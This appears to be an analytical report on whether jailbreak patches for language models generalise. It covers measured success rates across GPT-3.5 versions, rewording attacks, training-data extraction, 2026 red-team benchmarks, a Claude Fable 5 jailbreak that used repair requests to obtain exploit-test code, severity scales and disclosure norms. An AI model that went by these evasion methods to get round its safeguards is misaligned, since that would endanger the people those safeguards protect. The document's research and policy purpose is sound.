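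The researchers also put harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 is, inside the prompts that no longer worked. The November version still refused, so it was reacting to the jailbreak text rather than the question. This result and the unchanged rate for plain questions suggest a safeguard that detected jailbreak prompts but was no better at detecting harmful requests.

The rarer prompts lost 74% of their success between June and November, compared with 85% for the common ones, so patching a short list of famous prompts would not explain the results. Three of the rarer prompts still succeeded more than 80% of the time. Two came from Discord and one from FlowGPT, a website for sharing prompts.

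The researchers tested how far the safeguard reached by rewording the common prompts with machine translation, a language model and random typos. For the most effective prompts, the best method recovered 73% of the success rate lost since June. Across all 55 prompts, the average success rate rose from 0.103 to between 0.269 and 0.388, depending on the method, recovering between 29% and 50% of the loss.

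These figures give only a rough estimate of the generalization gap because the researchers did not run the reworded prompts on the June version. Assuming those prompts would have worked as well as the originals in June, success rates fell 57 points for the originals and 28 to 40 points for the reworded ones, a gap of 17 to 29 points. The researchers also counted how many rewordings it took to beat each original, usually fewer than ten. If the published rates are for the winning rewordings, some of the recovery was luck and the true gap was smaller. The safeguard seems to have covered more than exact wordings but much less than the techniques behind them.

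### What else changed between versions

Developers change models for many reasons, and some changes could affect jailbreaks by accident. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eight tasks, using identical prompts and little randomness. The June version of GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions and fewer opinion survey questions than the March version, so at least part of what might look like a safety improvement may have been a general tendency to avoid definite answers.

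The best-known result in "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" concerns prime numbers. The researchers gave the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 a list of 1,000 numbers, half of them prime, and asked whether each was prime, with an instruction to reason step by step. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. GPT-4 had stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. It also called nearly every number composite, which scores about 50% on a list that is half primes. The lower score therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 had lost the ability to test whether a number is prime, only that it no longer did so when asked this way.

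These changes are too large to be due to chance. On a second arithmetic task, 67.6% of GPT-4's answers differed between March and June. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Chen and colleagues found the same version gave a different answer 2.8% or 7.0% of the time when asked again.

Chen and colleagues suspected that many of the changes occurred because GPT-4 had become worse at following users' instructions. Many jailbreaks are long sets of instructions, so a model that follows instructions less closely may resist some of them even if nobody has patched them. It will also do worse on ordinary work.

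Between March and June, GPT-3.5's accuracy on prime numbers rose by 27 points, while the average success rate of the common jailbreaks changed by only about one point. A large update could therefore leave old jailbreaks working. This makes it more likely that the sudden failure of jailbreaks Shen and colleagues saw that November came from work aimed at jailbreaks rather than as a side effect of other changes, although a single earlier update is a small sample.

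Models can still change under an unchanged name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a test of ChatGPT-5 by Kirgis and colleagues (2026). They ran the test twice, two months apart, through an API name that the provider can point at new versions. Between the two runs, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed. Anyone who tested a jailbreak on the same two dates would have had trouble telling a patch apart from this wider change.

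### Old prompts and freshly generated ones

If a developer blocks only known prompts, new ones should keep working. *All in How You Ask for It* (Takemoto, 2024) tested this prediction on the same three versions of GPT-3.5. It used 390 forbidden questions and hand-written jailbreaks from Shen and colleagues' collection, assigning 24 jailbreaks to each question and counting a success if any of them produced an answer. For comparison, a language model generated new prompts against each version, with up to 25 attempts per question.

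The hand-written jailbreaks succeeded on 77.2% of questions in March, 66.1% in June and 51.3% in November. The freshly generated prompts succeeded on more than 80% each time, as Takemoto had expected.

The success rate of the hand-written prompts appears to fall much less sharply than the rate Shen and colleagues measured, partly because of the counting rule. A question still counts as a success if only one of the 24 jailbreaks works, so a patch could block most of the prompts without changing the rate much.

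The counting rule does not fully explain the difference between the two studies' rates. The share of questions answered with at least one of 24 prompts cannot be lower than the average share answered with each prompt. Yet Takemoto's rate for June, 66.1%, is slightly below the 67.1% average that Shen and colleagues reported for single prompts. The studies must also have differed in how they selected prompts, how they judged answers, or both. The trend within each study is therefore more reliable than a comparison of their levels.

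Takemoto's result is good evidence that GPT-3.5 remained easy to jailbreak throughout 2023. It is weaker evidence of how broadly the November safeguard worked, because the generated prompts used a different technique from the hand-written ones and were adapted to whichever version was being tested. The safeguard could have blocked every variant of the old techniques and still missed the new one.

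### Patching an exploit without fixing the vulnerability

*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), which reported a privacy flaw in ChatGPT, distinguishes stopping an attack from removing the weakness behind it. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT not to recite its training data, but an odd, repetitive request eventually made it abandon its usual conversational style. Most of what followed was nonsense, though a small fraction was copied word for word from the training data.

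For about $200, the researchers recovered several megabytes of ChatGPT's training data, and some outputs contained real contact details. They confirmed the copying by comparing the output with about 10 terabytes of text from the internet. In their most effective set-up, more than 5% of the output consisted of exact copies 50 tokens long. Standard tests had found almost no memorised text in ChatGPT, so a good score on those tests was weak evidence that a different request could not extract it.

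The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August 2023, waited 90 days and published on 28 November. 404 Media's *Google Researchers' Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data* reports that ChatGPT refused the published request when the outlet's journalists tried it, and that OpenAI had patched the attack.

The researchers had already explained in their post, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, why a refusal like this would prove little. They define a vulnerability as a flaw that someone could attack, and an exploit as an attack that uses it. In their example from ordinary software, a program inserts whatever users type into its database commands. A firewall can block any input that contains a particular destructive command, but other inputs can still do the same damage because the program handles them unsafely.

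ChatGPT was vulnerable because it had memorised training text and because a prompt could make it diverge from its trained behaviour. The repetitive request was only one way to exploit this. OpenAI could stop it by filtering such requests or training the model to refuse them, but the memorised text would remain in the model. The researchers expected that very different requests might still extract it.

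The distinction is sound, but there is little evidence about this particular patch. A journalist's failed attempt does not give a success rate or test variants of the request. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the conference version of the research, presents two attacks that undo a model's alignment and recover training data. One would expect a second attack if the underlying weakness was broader than the repetitive request, but its existence alone does not show how well the 2023 patch held.

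### Eleven published attacks on newer models

Current models resist the attacks of 2023 much better than the models studied at the time did. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 published jailbreak methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models of different ages, with 60 harmful questions for each method. Success rates were generally lower on newer models, most clearly within a model family. The researchers took this as a sign that safety training had improved.

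That may well be true, but the design favors newer models. When a method needed a model to help produce its prompts, the researchers used Llama 2 7B or GPT-4o mini, then ran the resulting prompts on all 12 models. A prompt developed against an older model may fail on a newer one simply because the two respond to different wordings. When Takemoto generated new prompts against each version of GPT-3.5, there was no comparable decline.

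All 11 methods were also public, and the study included no new variants of them, so some of the decline may come from prompt-specific patches.

Model size also complicates the comparison. Huang and colleagues found that jailbreaks sometimes succeeded less often on smaller models than on larger ones because the smaller models could not follow complicated prompts and gave incoherent or irrelevant answers. A small model, old or new, could therefore look safer than it is.

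The study's greatest strength is its judge, which counts a jailbreak as successful only if the reply fully answers the original question. The team hand-labelled 330 replies that contained no stock refusal phrase, and about 22% met this standard. On the same replies, one existing judge found 98.6% of the real successes but also accepted many failures, and two others found none. The small model that scored the 12 targets found 90.4% of the real successes, and 88.0% of the replies it counted as successes were genuine.

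Because the judge is so strict, the falling success rates are unlikely to come from newer models phrasing their refusals differently. But the team trained and checked the judge on replies from older models, so its accuracy on the newest ones is less certain.

### New combinations against leading models

Timm and colleagues avoided reusing old prompts by testing new combinations of known techniques. They generated 1,000 combinations at random and had an experienced tester assemble 500 more. The tester chose techniques that tend to work in practice but did not adjust them to any particular model.

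| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

More than three quarters of the expert combinations worked as universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 in at least one of five fields, and nearly half did on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The tester mostly made better use of weaknesses that random search had also exposed. Random and expert success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten model-field pairs.

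To reduce testing, the researchers screened each combination on 8 requests per field, then tested the survivors on 24 new requests and finally on all 72. A combination had to succeed on half of the requests in each of the first two rounds and on three quarters in the last. The final threshold was in effect higher than three quarters, because the automated judge missed 23.6% of real jailbreaks in the validation sample. At that error rate, a combination that worked on 90% of requests would score only about 69% and fail to qualify. The judge may do better on very effective jailbreaks, which often produce more blatant answers, but the count of universal jailbreaks is probably still too low.

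The absence of universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in these tests is still the best evidence in the recent studies that some defences extend beyond published prompts. A blocklist of public jailbreaks would not have stopped hundreds of new combinations. Timm and colleagues attribute the result to more than a year of work on layered defences at Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies' previous models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in the same tests, so the results do not show when the improvement happened or which layer caused it.

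Broad over-refusal could also contribute to the zeros. All 360 requests in the test were harmful, so a model that refused every question in an unusual format would have scored just as well. The researchers also left out adaptive attacks, which they expected to work better against the strongest models.

The comparison of Grok 4.3 with Grok 4.5 is closer to a before-and-after test. Ten of the expert combinations were universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, the number stayed about the same or rose, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5. If the developer had blocked particular techniques, their success should have fallen in every field, so the pattern looks more like extra protection for biology.

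That conclusion needs some caution because a jailbreak counts as universal only if its success rate is above a threshold. If ten combinations each slipped from 76% to 74%, the count would also fall from ten to zero, even though biology would be hardly any safer. The average success rate for biology is a better measure of the size of the improvement than the count.

### Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1

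Results from adaptive attacks on Anthropic's models are less reassuring. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three of the models with 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from insults to malware. An uncensored open model wrote the jailbreaks using two methods. Tree search develops several prompts at once and revises them based on the target's answers, while persuasion rewrites each request once without seeing any answer. A reply counted as harmful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, agreed that it was.

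| Measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate of tree search | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| Success rate of persuasion | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Success rate of both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Attempts that received any reply | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| Tree search, counting only attempts with a reply | 10.13% | 9.74% | 12.07% |
| Persuasion, counting only attempts with a reply | 3.07% | 0.69% | 9.50% |

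Robustness improved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then fell in Fable 5.1, a point release. Both changes hold whether Franco requires one judge or all five to rate a reply as harmful. The comparison between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 is less certain, because Opus 4.8 is less robust when one or two judges are enough.

Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from empty replies. It returned nothing on 44% of attempts, and when it did reply, tree search succeeded almost as often as on Opus 4.8. Franco therefore distinguishes refusal from robustness. But an empty reply still makes the service safer, whether it comes from the model or a filter. The improvement would be false only if the service also blocked many harmless requests, which Franco did not measure.

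The results for persuasion were different. Fable 5 resisted persuasion far better than the other two models, even when it replied, but the success rate rose 18-fold in Fable 5.1. Customers could not have predicted this increase from the version number.

The main reason to doubt the reversal is that Franco used a newer model to write the jailbreaks against Fable 5.1, some months after the other tests. Franco argues that a stronger attacker should help all attacks about equally, whereas persuasion improved far more than tree search. But there is good reason to expect an uneven effect. A better writer could help persuasion much more, because persuasion depends on a single convincing prompt, while tree search can make up for a weak writer by trying again.

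Other results suggest that the attacker does not explain the whole change. Under tree search, the success rate for requests about child safety fell from 10.17% on Fable 5 to 5.49% on Fable 5.1, which a stronger attacker would not cause. Franco considers the direction of the overall change more reliable than its size. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would separate the attacker's effect from the model's, but Franco has not done this.

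Ready-made disguises did much worse than the adaptive attacks. Franco made nearly 47,000 attempts on each of the two older models, using encodings, split-up requests and role-play templates. These attempts succeeded 0.17% of the time on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. Prompt-specific patches would produce low rates like these, but so would models that had learned to handle these formats properly. Franco did not test the same disguises on earlier models or with harmless questions inside the disguises.

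The Opus 4.8 results are compatible with those of Timm and colleagues, who found no universal jailbreak for that model. Timm and colleagues looked for a fixed jailbreak that worked on most requests in a dangerous field, while Franco counted individual requests and let the attacker write a new prompt for each one. A model can therefore resist every universal jailbreak in a test and still answer hundreds of separate harmful requests.

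### Prompt-specific patches or real improvement

None of these studies follows the full before-and-after protocol, but some separate the two readings, prompt-specific patches and real improvement, much better than others.

| Study | How well it separates the readings | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Well | Has original, reworded and harmless prompts, but no reworded prompts on the earlier versions |
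| Takemoto | Fairly well | Tests old and new prompts on every version, but the new ones use another technique |
| Timm and colleagues | Fairly well | Uses new combinations, but does not run the original public prompts |
| Franco | Fairly well | Writes new attacks for successive versions, but changes the attacker |
| Huang and colleagues, *JailMeter* | Poorly | Uses published methods, with prompts developed on older models |
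| Chen and colleagues | Poorly | Documents large changes without isolating their causes |
| *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* | Poorly | Explains the distinction but does not test variants after the patch |

The 2023 evidence suggests that the patches were narrow, but broader than a list of exact prompts. GPT-3.5 refused arithmetic questions placed inside old jailbreaks, answered as many forbidden questions asked without a jailbreak as before, and remained easy to attack with new prompts. A general improvement in safety would not produce this combination. Ordinary retraining could explain it, but only if it taught the model to react to jailbreak prompts in particular.

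For at least some models, real improvement explains the 2026 results better than silent patching does. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood combinations of techniques that their developers could not have seen in that exact form, and Fable 5 withstood newly written persuasion much better than Opus 4.8 did. New combinations of well-known techniques still worked on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the improvement is not universal. It may not be permanent either, if Fable 5.1's weaker results hold up.

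The recent results also suggest a possibility between the two readings, in which a developer protects one subject against many techniques and leaves others exposed. Grok 4.5 improved only in biology. In Franco's tests, the success rate for cybersecurity requests fell from 9.24% on Opus 4.8 to 0.28% on Fable 5 and stayed low, at 1.17%, on Fable 5.1. But Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 45.6% of attempts involving psychological manipulation. Anthropic has dedicated classifiers for cybersecurity, which may be why that protection survived the new release. A patch of this kind would pass a test with reworded prompts in the protected subject, so a tester would have to try the same jailbreaks on other subjects to find its limits.

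None of the 2026 studies measures the generalization gap for a particular patch. Follow-up tests after disclosure can come close, but in *For Research Purpose Only*, He and Li (2026) ran theirs on GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model than those in their main experiments, so both the model and developers' knowledge of the attack had changed.

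## The Claude Fable 5 patch of June 2026

In June 2026, after a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5, Anthropic announced a fix, described the behaviour it targeted and published a figure for how well it worked. Outsiders therefore know far more than usual about this patch, which makes it a useful comparison with silent ones, but they still cannot tell how well it stops variants of the jailbreak.

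### Release and withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, together with Claude Mythos 5. The two share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Fable 5 was open to everyone, so Anthropic relied on its safeguards to keep the public from using the underlying model's ability to find and exploit software flaws, which Anthropic says exceeds that of all but the most skilled human experts.

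Internal and external testers had already spent 1,000 hours attacking those safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, according to an Anthropic figure cited by CyberScoop. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), reports that the UK AI Security Institute did develop a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours, and within days extended it to longer tasks that the model carries out as an agent.

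Within days of the release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past the safeguards. The clearest public description is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by the company's founder, Katie Moussouris, who helped write the international standards for disclosing and handling software flaws. Anthropic showed her the researchers' report and asked for her opinion. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts for testing the repairs.

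Anthropic says the model identified a number of vulnerabilities and wrote code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. The two descriptions may well be compatible, because a common way to test a repair is to attempt the attack and see whether it still works. But code that exploits a flaw sounds more dangerous than a script that tests a repair, and much of the later argument depended on which description people accepted.

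At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order that barred foreign nationals from using either model, including those inside the United States and Anthropic's own employees. CNAS describes the order as the first use of export control powers to restrict an AI model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Willison (2026), a software developer who was sending Fable 5 a short message every minute, lost access at 9:59 that evening.

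The public therefore had less than four days with the original safeguards. After learning of the jailbreak, people had at most a few hours to test variants of it, without the researchers' prompts.

### The dispute over the order

David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's side the next day. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or take Fable 5 offline, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the administration then issued the order "reluctantly" and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic had patched the jailbreak. He found it hard to see how a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could not be serious.

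This argument is most persuasive before anyone knows how much a jailbreak allows. A jailbreak first demonstrated on simple flaws may also work on harder ones, and attackers can keep using it if the model stays online during the investigation. Officials may also have had a separate concern, as a person familiar with the matter told the news outlet Semafor that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak.

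In its statement on the day of the order, Anthropic called the finding "narrow" and "non-universal" and complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It objected to recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users over such a jailbreak. Its later tests support much of its position. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration.

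That is good evidence that the results in the Amazon report were of little extra use to attackers, but weaker evidence about the technique that produced them. The researchers worked with known or planted flaws, which Anthropic considered relatively simple, so their experiment could not show whether the technique would bring out abilities that only Fable 5 has. Anthropic says the technique exposed no such abilities, but its announcement does not describe any tests on harder code.

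Moussouris questioned whether there had been a jailbreak at all. People who defend software need to ask a model to repair code, explain the repair and write tests for it, and she considered the researchers' prompts ordinary requests of this kind. Kahn (2026) reports that she found the technique easy but thought Fable 5's value to defenders outweighed the risk. Her opinion carries weight because she had read the report and said Anthropic was not paying her. She also predicted that Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse at defensive work.

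Dozens of security experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order. They called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to CyberScoop. Apart from Moussouris, the signatories had apparently not read the Amazon report, so their letter is better evidence of how much defenders valued the models than of how serious the jailbreak was. Senator Mark Warner doubted whether the order was based on security concerns, given the administration's hostility towards Anthropic.

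In a later post on Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic classes repairing simple or known flaws as benign. Finding flaws that other models can already find is low-risk, although the classifiers deliberately block much of it as a safety margin. Exploit development is high-risk, and Fable 5 should refuse it. By these rules, the repairs were harmless and the search for flaws was a borderline case, but the safeguards arguably should have stopped the exploit demonstration. Anthropic does not address this in its summary of the episode, which describes the technique as involving only routine defensive work.

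### The new classifier

On 26 June, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American users. They included more than 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new safety classifier. Anthropic had worked closely with the government to train the classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report.

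Outsiders can learn much more from Anthropic's announcement than they could from a silent patch, but it leaves gaps on almost every point.

| Subject | What Anthropic disclosed | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after the patch | How long the classifier took to build |
| Target | The behaviour described in the Amazon report | The prompts and the report itself |
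| Reported technique | The classifier blocks it in over 99% of cases | The success rate before the patch, the number of attempts and what counts as a case |
| Variants | Nothing | Success rates before and after the patch |
| Harmless requests | More false alarms in routine coding and debugging | How many more |
| Blocked requests | The user gets a notice, and Opus 4.8 takes over | How often Opus 4.8 then completes the task |
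| Outside tests | CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and thought highly of them | CAISI's methods and figures |

Of the four numbers needed to calculate the generalization gap, Anthropic published only the reported technique's success rate after the patch, which is below 1%. The missing rates for variants matter most, because that figure is compatible with both a broad patch and a narrow one. Suppose the technique and its variants both succeeded 90% of the time before the patch. If the variants now succeed 5% of the time, the gap is about 4 points and the patch is broad. If they succeed 80% of the time, the gap is about 79 points and the patch is narrow.

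The meaning of "over 99%" also depends on what Anthropic counted. A thousand runs of one prompt on one file would reveal little about other files or wordings. Anthropic would come close to testing variants if it used a thousand differently worded requests about different programs. Even with a 1% failure rate, a persistent user would probably get through eventually, although Anthropic says what still gets through is too vague to help an attacker.

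The rise in false alarms does not show how broad the patch is. The classifier may be reacting to a whole type of request, whatever the wording, or only to the researchers' wording, which was so ordinary that even a filter this narrow would probably catch many harmless requests.

CAISI may be able to answer the question, because it tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. If it ran reworded versions of the technique against both, it has all the numbers needed for the calculation. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026), a newsletter article for security professionals, reports that CAISI independently verified the 99% figure. In its announcement, Anthropic says only that CAISI agreed that the old and new safeguards are "extraordinarily strong". That judgement includes the safeguards that the Amazon researchers got past, so it cannot show how much the patch improved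 them. Fable 5 also held up in the July tests that FAR.AI summarises in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), but those tests were for universal jailbreaks, and Amazon's was narrow.

Rerouting makes the patch's practical effect harder to judge. A blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which in Anthropic's tests found the same flaws and reproduced the same exploit demonstration. For those flaws, the user may learn much the same thing despite the block. The classifier would make a bigger difference for flaws that only Fable 5 can find.

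Moussouris thought the patch had confirmed her warning. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she complains that coding and debugging work now goes to a weaker model, and that organisations that don't qualify for Mythos 5 will suffer most. She was right that the patch disrupts some defensive work, as Anthropic had acknowledged, but outsiders can't judge how much without a false-alarm rate. Her earlier claim that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour looks too strong if the 99% figure also holds for variants, and about right if it doesn't.

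### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic and the government had argued over how serious the jailbreak was without a common way of measuring it. In its 30 June announcement, Anthropic outlined a severity scale it was drafting for this purpose with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Anthropic detailed in a later post, has four axes.

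| Axis | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The output is at expert level, or greatly speeds up experts, and misuse would have severe consequences | Existing tools, including weaker AI models, can do the same |
| Breadth of capability gain | The technique works on many targets, tasks or types of attack | The technique works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponization | The model does most of the work, and the user needs little skill with language models | The user needs skilled prompting and many retries |
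| Discoverability | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential |

Capability gain depends partly on output quality. If a jailbroken model lists many supposed flaws and only an expert can tell which are real, the score is lower because the attacker still needs that expertise.

The total of the four scores determines the level: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Assessors may raise this level but not lower it. They might raise it if a narrow, unreliable jailbreak had produced a new critical flaw in widely used software, or if the jailbreak was much more dangerous when combined with others that were still open.

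The floor prevents a developer from arguing for a lower score afterwards, but it does not guarantee that the original score was right. On Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon jailbreak would probably score zero for capability gain, because weaker models could do the same things. That alone would keep it at CJS-0, even though Moussouris found the technique easy. A jailbreak that took two models offline for more than two weeks might therefore be ranked as informational because of the developer's own comparison with other models.

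Capability gain also changes over time. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same discovery is serious in 2021 but counts for nothing today. Scoring this way makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but it makes the scale a poor record of robustness. A jailbreak can drop to CJS-0 without any patch because other tools now provide the same capability. Moussouris expects many foreign and open models to match Fable 5 within months, so some jailbreaks could drop quickly.

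### Breadth across tasks and survival under rewording

Breadth measures the range of targets, tasks and types of attack on which a technique works. It is the closest axis to the question of how far a patch reaches, but it doesn't measure how many wordings of the technique still work, which outsiders need to know to judge a patch.

A hypothetical jailbreak has five wordings, each of which works on the same ten tasks, and the developer blocks only the wording that a researcher reported. An assessor who reruns that wording finds that it fails on all ten tasks and gives it the lowest score for breadth. An assessor who tries all five wordings finds that the technique still works on all ten tasks. Anthropic defines breadth in terms of a technique, not a prompt, which is a reason to try all five. But the draft's questions cover only targets and tasks, so an assessor could follow the draft exactly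 without rewording the prompt.

A jailbreak's breadth also doesn't determine how hard it is to patch. An elaborate prompt that works on every task would score high for breadth, but if it fails when anyone changes a few words, a simple filter could stop it. A plain request that produces only one kind of harmful result would score low, but if people can phrase it in hundreds of ways, a developer could hardly block it without disturbing other users. If Moussouris is right, the Amazon jailbreak was closer to the plain request. Its narrowness limited the damage it could do, but there was no reason to expect a patch for the reported wording to stop other wordings.

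CNAS proposed its own scheme on 26 June, with four axes called universality, depth, unlocks and diffusion. Universality is close to breadth in Anthropic's scheme, and unlocks measures how dangerous the resulting content is. Depth distinguishes jailbreaks that work in a single exchange from those that last through a long conversation or an extended task by an AI agent. Diffusion measures how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak, and distinguishes a published technique from a published prompt, which anyone can copy.

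None of these axes measures whether an attack still works when reworded, either. But CNAS recommends that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported attack "and its variants" and test it on models across the industry. If they did so before and after a patch, they would have the rates that are missing from Anthropic's announcement.

### Criticism and later proposals

Anthropic based its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber considers the scale's four axes a solid start but warns against repeating the mistakes of CVSS. A CVSS score does not reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or whether the affected system is exposed to attackers. The article cites research in which choosing flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random, and notes that the US government's cybersecurity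 agency has stopped using the scores to set repair deadlines.

The CJS scale also omits how a company uses a model. As Resilient Cyber argues, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. The developer that assigns the level may not know which its customers have built.

Resilient Cyber also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates. It suggests moving the work to a body with wider membership, such as the software security organisation OWASP, which is developing a broader scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The newsletter's author is a founding member of that project and so has a stake in it. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, so the move would reduce the developers' influence but not remove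 it.

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported that by November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of leading AI developers, had proposed its own CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which resemble three of the axes in Anthropic's draft. A common scale would spare governments and researchers from translating between company systems, but it would still belong to the developers. If scope means only the range of tasks, it has the same weakness as breadth, because a jailbreak's grade could fall after a patch that blocked only the reported wording.

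## Disclosure rules borrowed from software security

Software companies had to decide how much to reveal about security flaws long before AI developers did. They usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw reports it privately, the company gets a limited time to fix it, and the flaw then becomes public. AI developers have copied the private report and the fix, but they often leave out the publication that would keep a patch from being silent.

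### From private report to public advisory

Suppose a researcher finds that a specially made file can take over any computer that opens it in a popular document viewer. The researcher privately reports the flaw to the vendor, the viewer's maker. The report gives the version tested and the steps that trigger the flaw. It usually includes a proof of concept, a file or short program that demonstrates the attack.

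The vendor's engineers follow the steps to reproduce the flaw. If they succeed, they look for the faulty code and check which other versions contain it. They can also repeat the steps after the fix to test whether it worked.

While the vendor works on a fix, the researcher keeps the flaw secret for a limited period, called an embargo. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes an embargo of a few months as the older norm in software. During that time, researchers could still share their findings privately with others affected. The deadline matters because a vendor that could keep the flaw secret indefinitely would have little reason to hurry.

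When the fix is ready, the vendor releases a new version and publishes an advisory. The advisory normally includes an identifier for the flaw, such as a number in the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, and lists the affected versions and the first fixed one. In the example, versions 4.0 to 4.6 might be affected and 4.7 fixed. Users can check whether their version is affected. Researchers can install 4.6 and 4.7 and check that the proof of concept works on the old version and fails on the new one.

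When a flaw affects several vendors, someone has to coordinate their response. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. It accepts reports, arranges fixes and embargoes among the vendors, and publishes advisories. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that this keeps any single vendor from suppressing a finding indefinitely.

The procedure can break down if either side stops trusting the other. An independent researcher recently published six Microsoft vulnerabilities. Barton-Cooper and Gleave treat this as a warning of what happens when vendors make legal threats or break commitments made in good faith.

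### Why silent software patches draw criticism

A vendor can also fix a flaw without an advisory by including the change in a routine update. Customers then don't know the update is urgent. Many organisations test updates before installing them, and they have no reason to speed up testing for what looks like minor maintenance.

Attackers can compare the old version with the new one and work out what the vendor changed. *Aftershock* (2026) studies the opportunity attackers have between a public fix and its installation. A silent patch can increase that opportunity. Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 organisations use the document viewer. If they know the update is urgent, half of those still exposed install it each week, and about 63 remain exposed after four weeks. If they think it is routine, a tenth of those still exposed install it each week, and about 656 remain.

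An advisory also helps attackers, who can learn from it where to look, so vendors often leave out the proof of concept at first. Patching silently protects customers from attackers who don't examine every update, but it leaves customers exposed for longer to attackers who do.

Outsiders also cannot check a fix that nobody has announced, and even announced fixes can fail. *X.js* (2026) found advisories whose test exploit still worked on the version listed as patched. An outsider can catch such a mistake only because the advisory names a version that the vendor says is safe.

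### A hosted model updates for everyone at once

When the developer of a hosted model patches it, all customers get the new version at the same time without installing anything. This weakens one argument for secrecy, that publishing details will endanger people who have not yet installed the fix. An embargo on a jailbreak could therefore end soon after the patch, whereas the vendor of a document viewer might want to wait several more weeks for users to update.

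There are exceptions. A developer may release a patch in stages, and a new filter on its own service may not protect customers who use its model through another platform, such as Microsoft's Azure. But the companies involved control these updates and can tell when they are complete, whereas a software vendor can't be sure that every customer has installed a fix.

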